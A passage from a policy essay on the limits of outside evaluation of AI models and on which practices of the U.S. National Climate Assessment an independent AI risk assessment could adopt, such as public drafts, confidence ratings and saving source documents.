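If a model refuses to help a tester plan a cyberattack, the tester learns that its safeguards worked but not how much damage it could do without them. UK AISI and METR can sometimes arrange deeper access, but only if the company agrees. Downloadable models are easier to study because their developers cannot take the copies back. But they are often less capable than the best models that companies keep on their own computers, so they can be a poor guide to the most serious risks.

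Governments hold some evidence that companies may not be able to share either. For example, American nuclear security officials have tested Anthropic's models for knowledge that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Only people with security clearance can properly judge such a test, because the correct answers are secret. An outside assessment could cite the officials' conclusion but would have to take much of it on trust.

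AI findings also go out of date faster than most climate findings. UK AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would have grown about tenfold between the announcement of the U.S. Climate Collection and its first paper. Bengio's team has responded by publishing two shorter updates between its yearly editions, in October and November 2025. Shorter reports are less thorough, but a thorough assessment of models no longer in use would be little help to a government deciding what to do next.

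Saving an old report would also preserve less for AI than for climate. Researchers can reread the studies behind NCA5 and rerun many of the calculations. But if a developer withdraws a model that an AI report describes, nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. Evaluators could limit this loss by publishing detailed test results when it is safe.

### What outsiders can already combine

The lack of private evidence is less of a problem for a review of what is already public. Companies and UK AISI publish test results, and academics study harms such as fraud and discrimination without special access. Anyone can, without a government's permission, compare the published accounts of the summer 2026 incidents involving AI agents and look for what they have in common.

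The state laws should add companies' safety frameworks and, later, Illinois's audit reports to this material. A university, a professional society or the National Academies could combine these documents into an assessment of national risk. The assessment would need experts on hospitals, banking and power supplies as well as AI.

An outside team could adopt several practices from the National Climate Assessment with little extra work. It could publish its drafts, answer comments in public, rate its confidence in each finding and list the evidence that companies refused to provide. If a company allowed tests only on condition that it approve the results, the team could say so beside the finding. Readers could then tell which conclusions relied on a developer's claims rather than open evidence.

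The team should also save the documents it uses, because a company can revise its safety documents or remove them from its website. Researchers can keep dated copies for their own use and quote from them, but they may need permission to republish a whole document, since the company usually owns the copyright. Most British government publications, by contrast, carry a licence that lets people copy and republish them. A state law that requires a company to publish a safety framework could also require it to let others republish every version.
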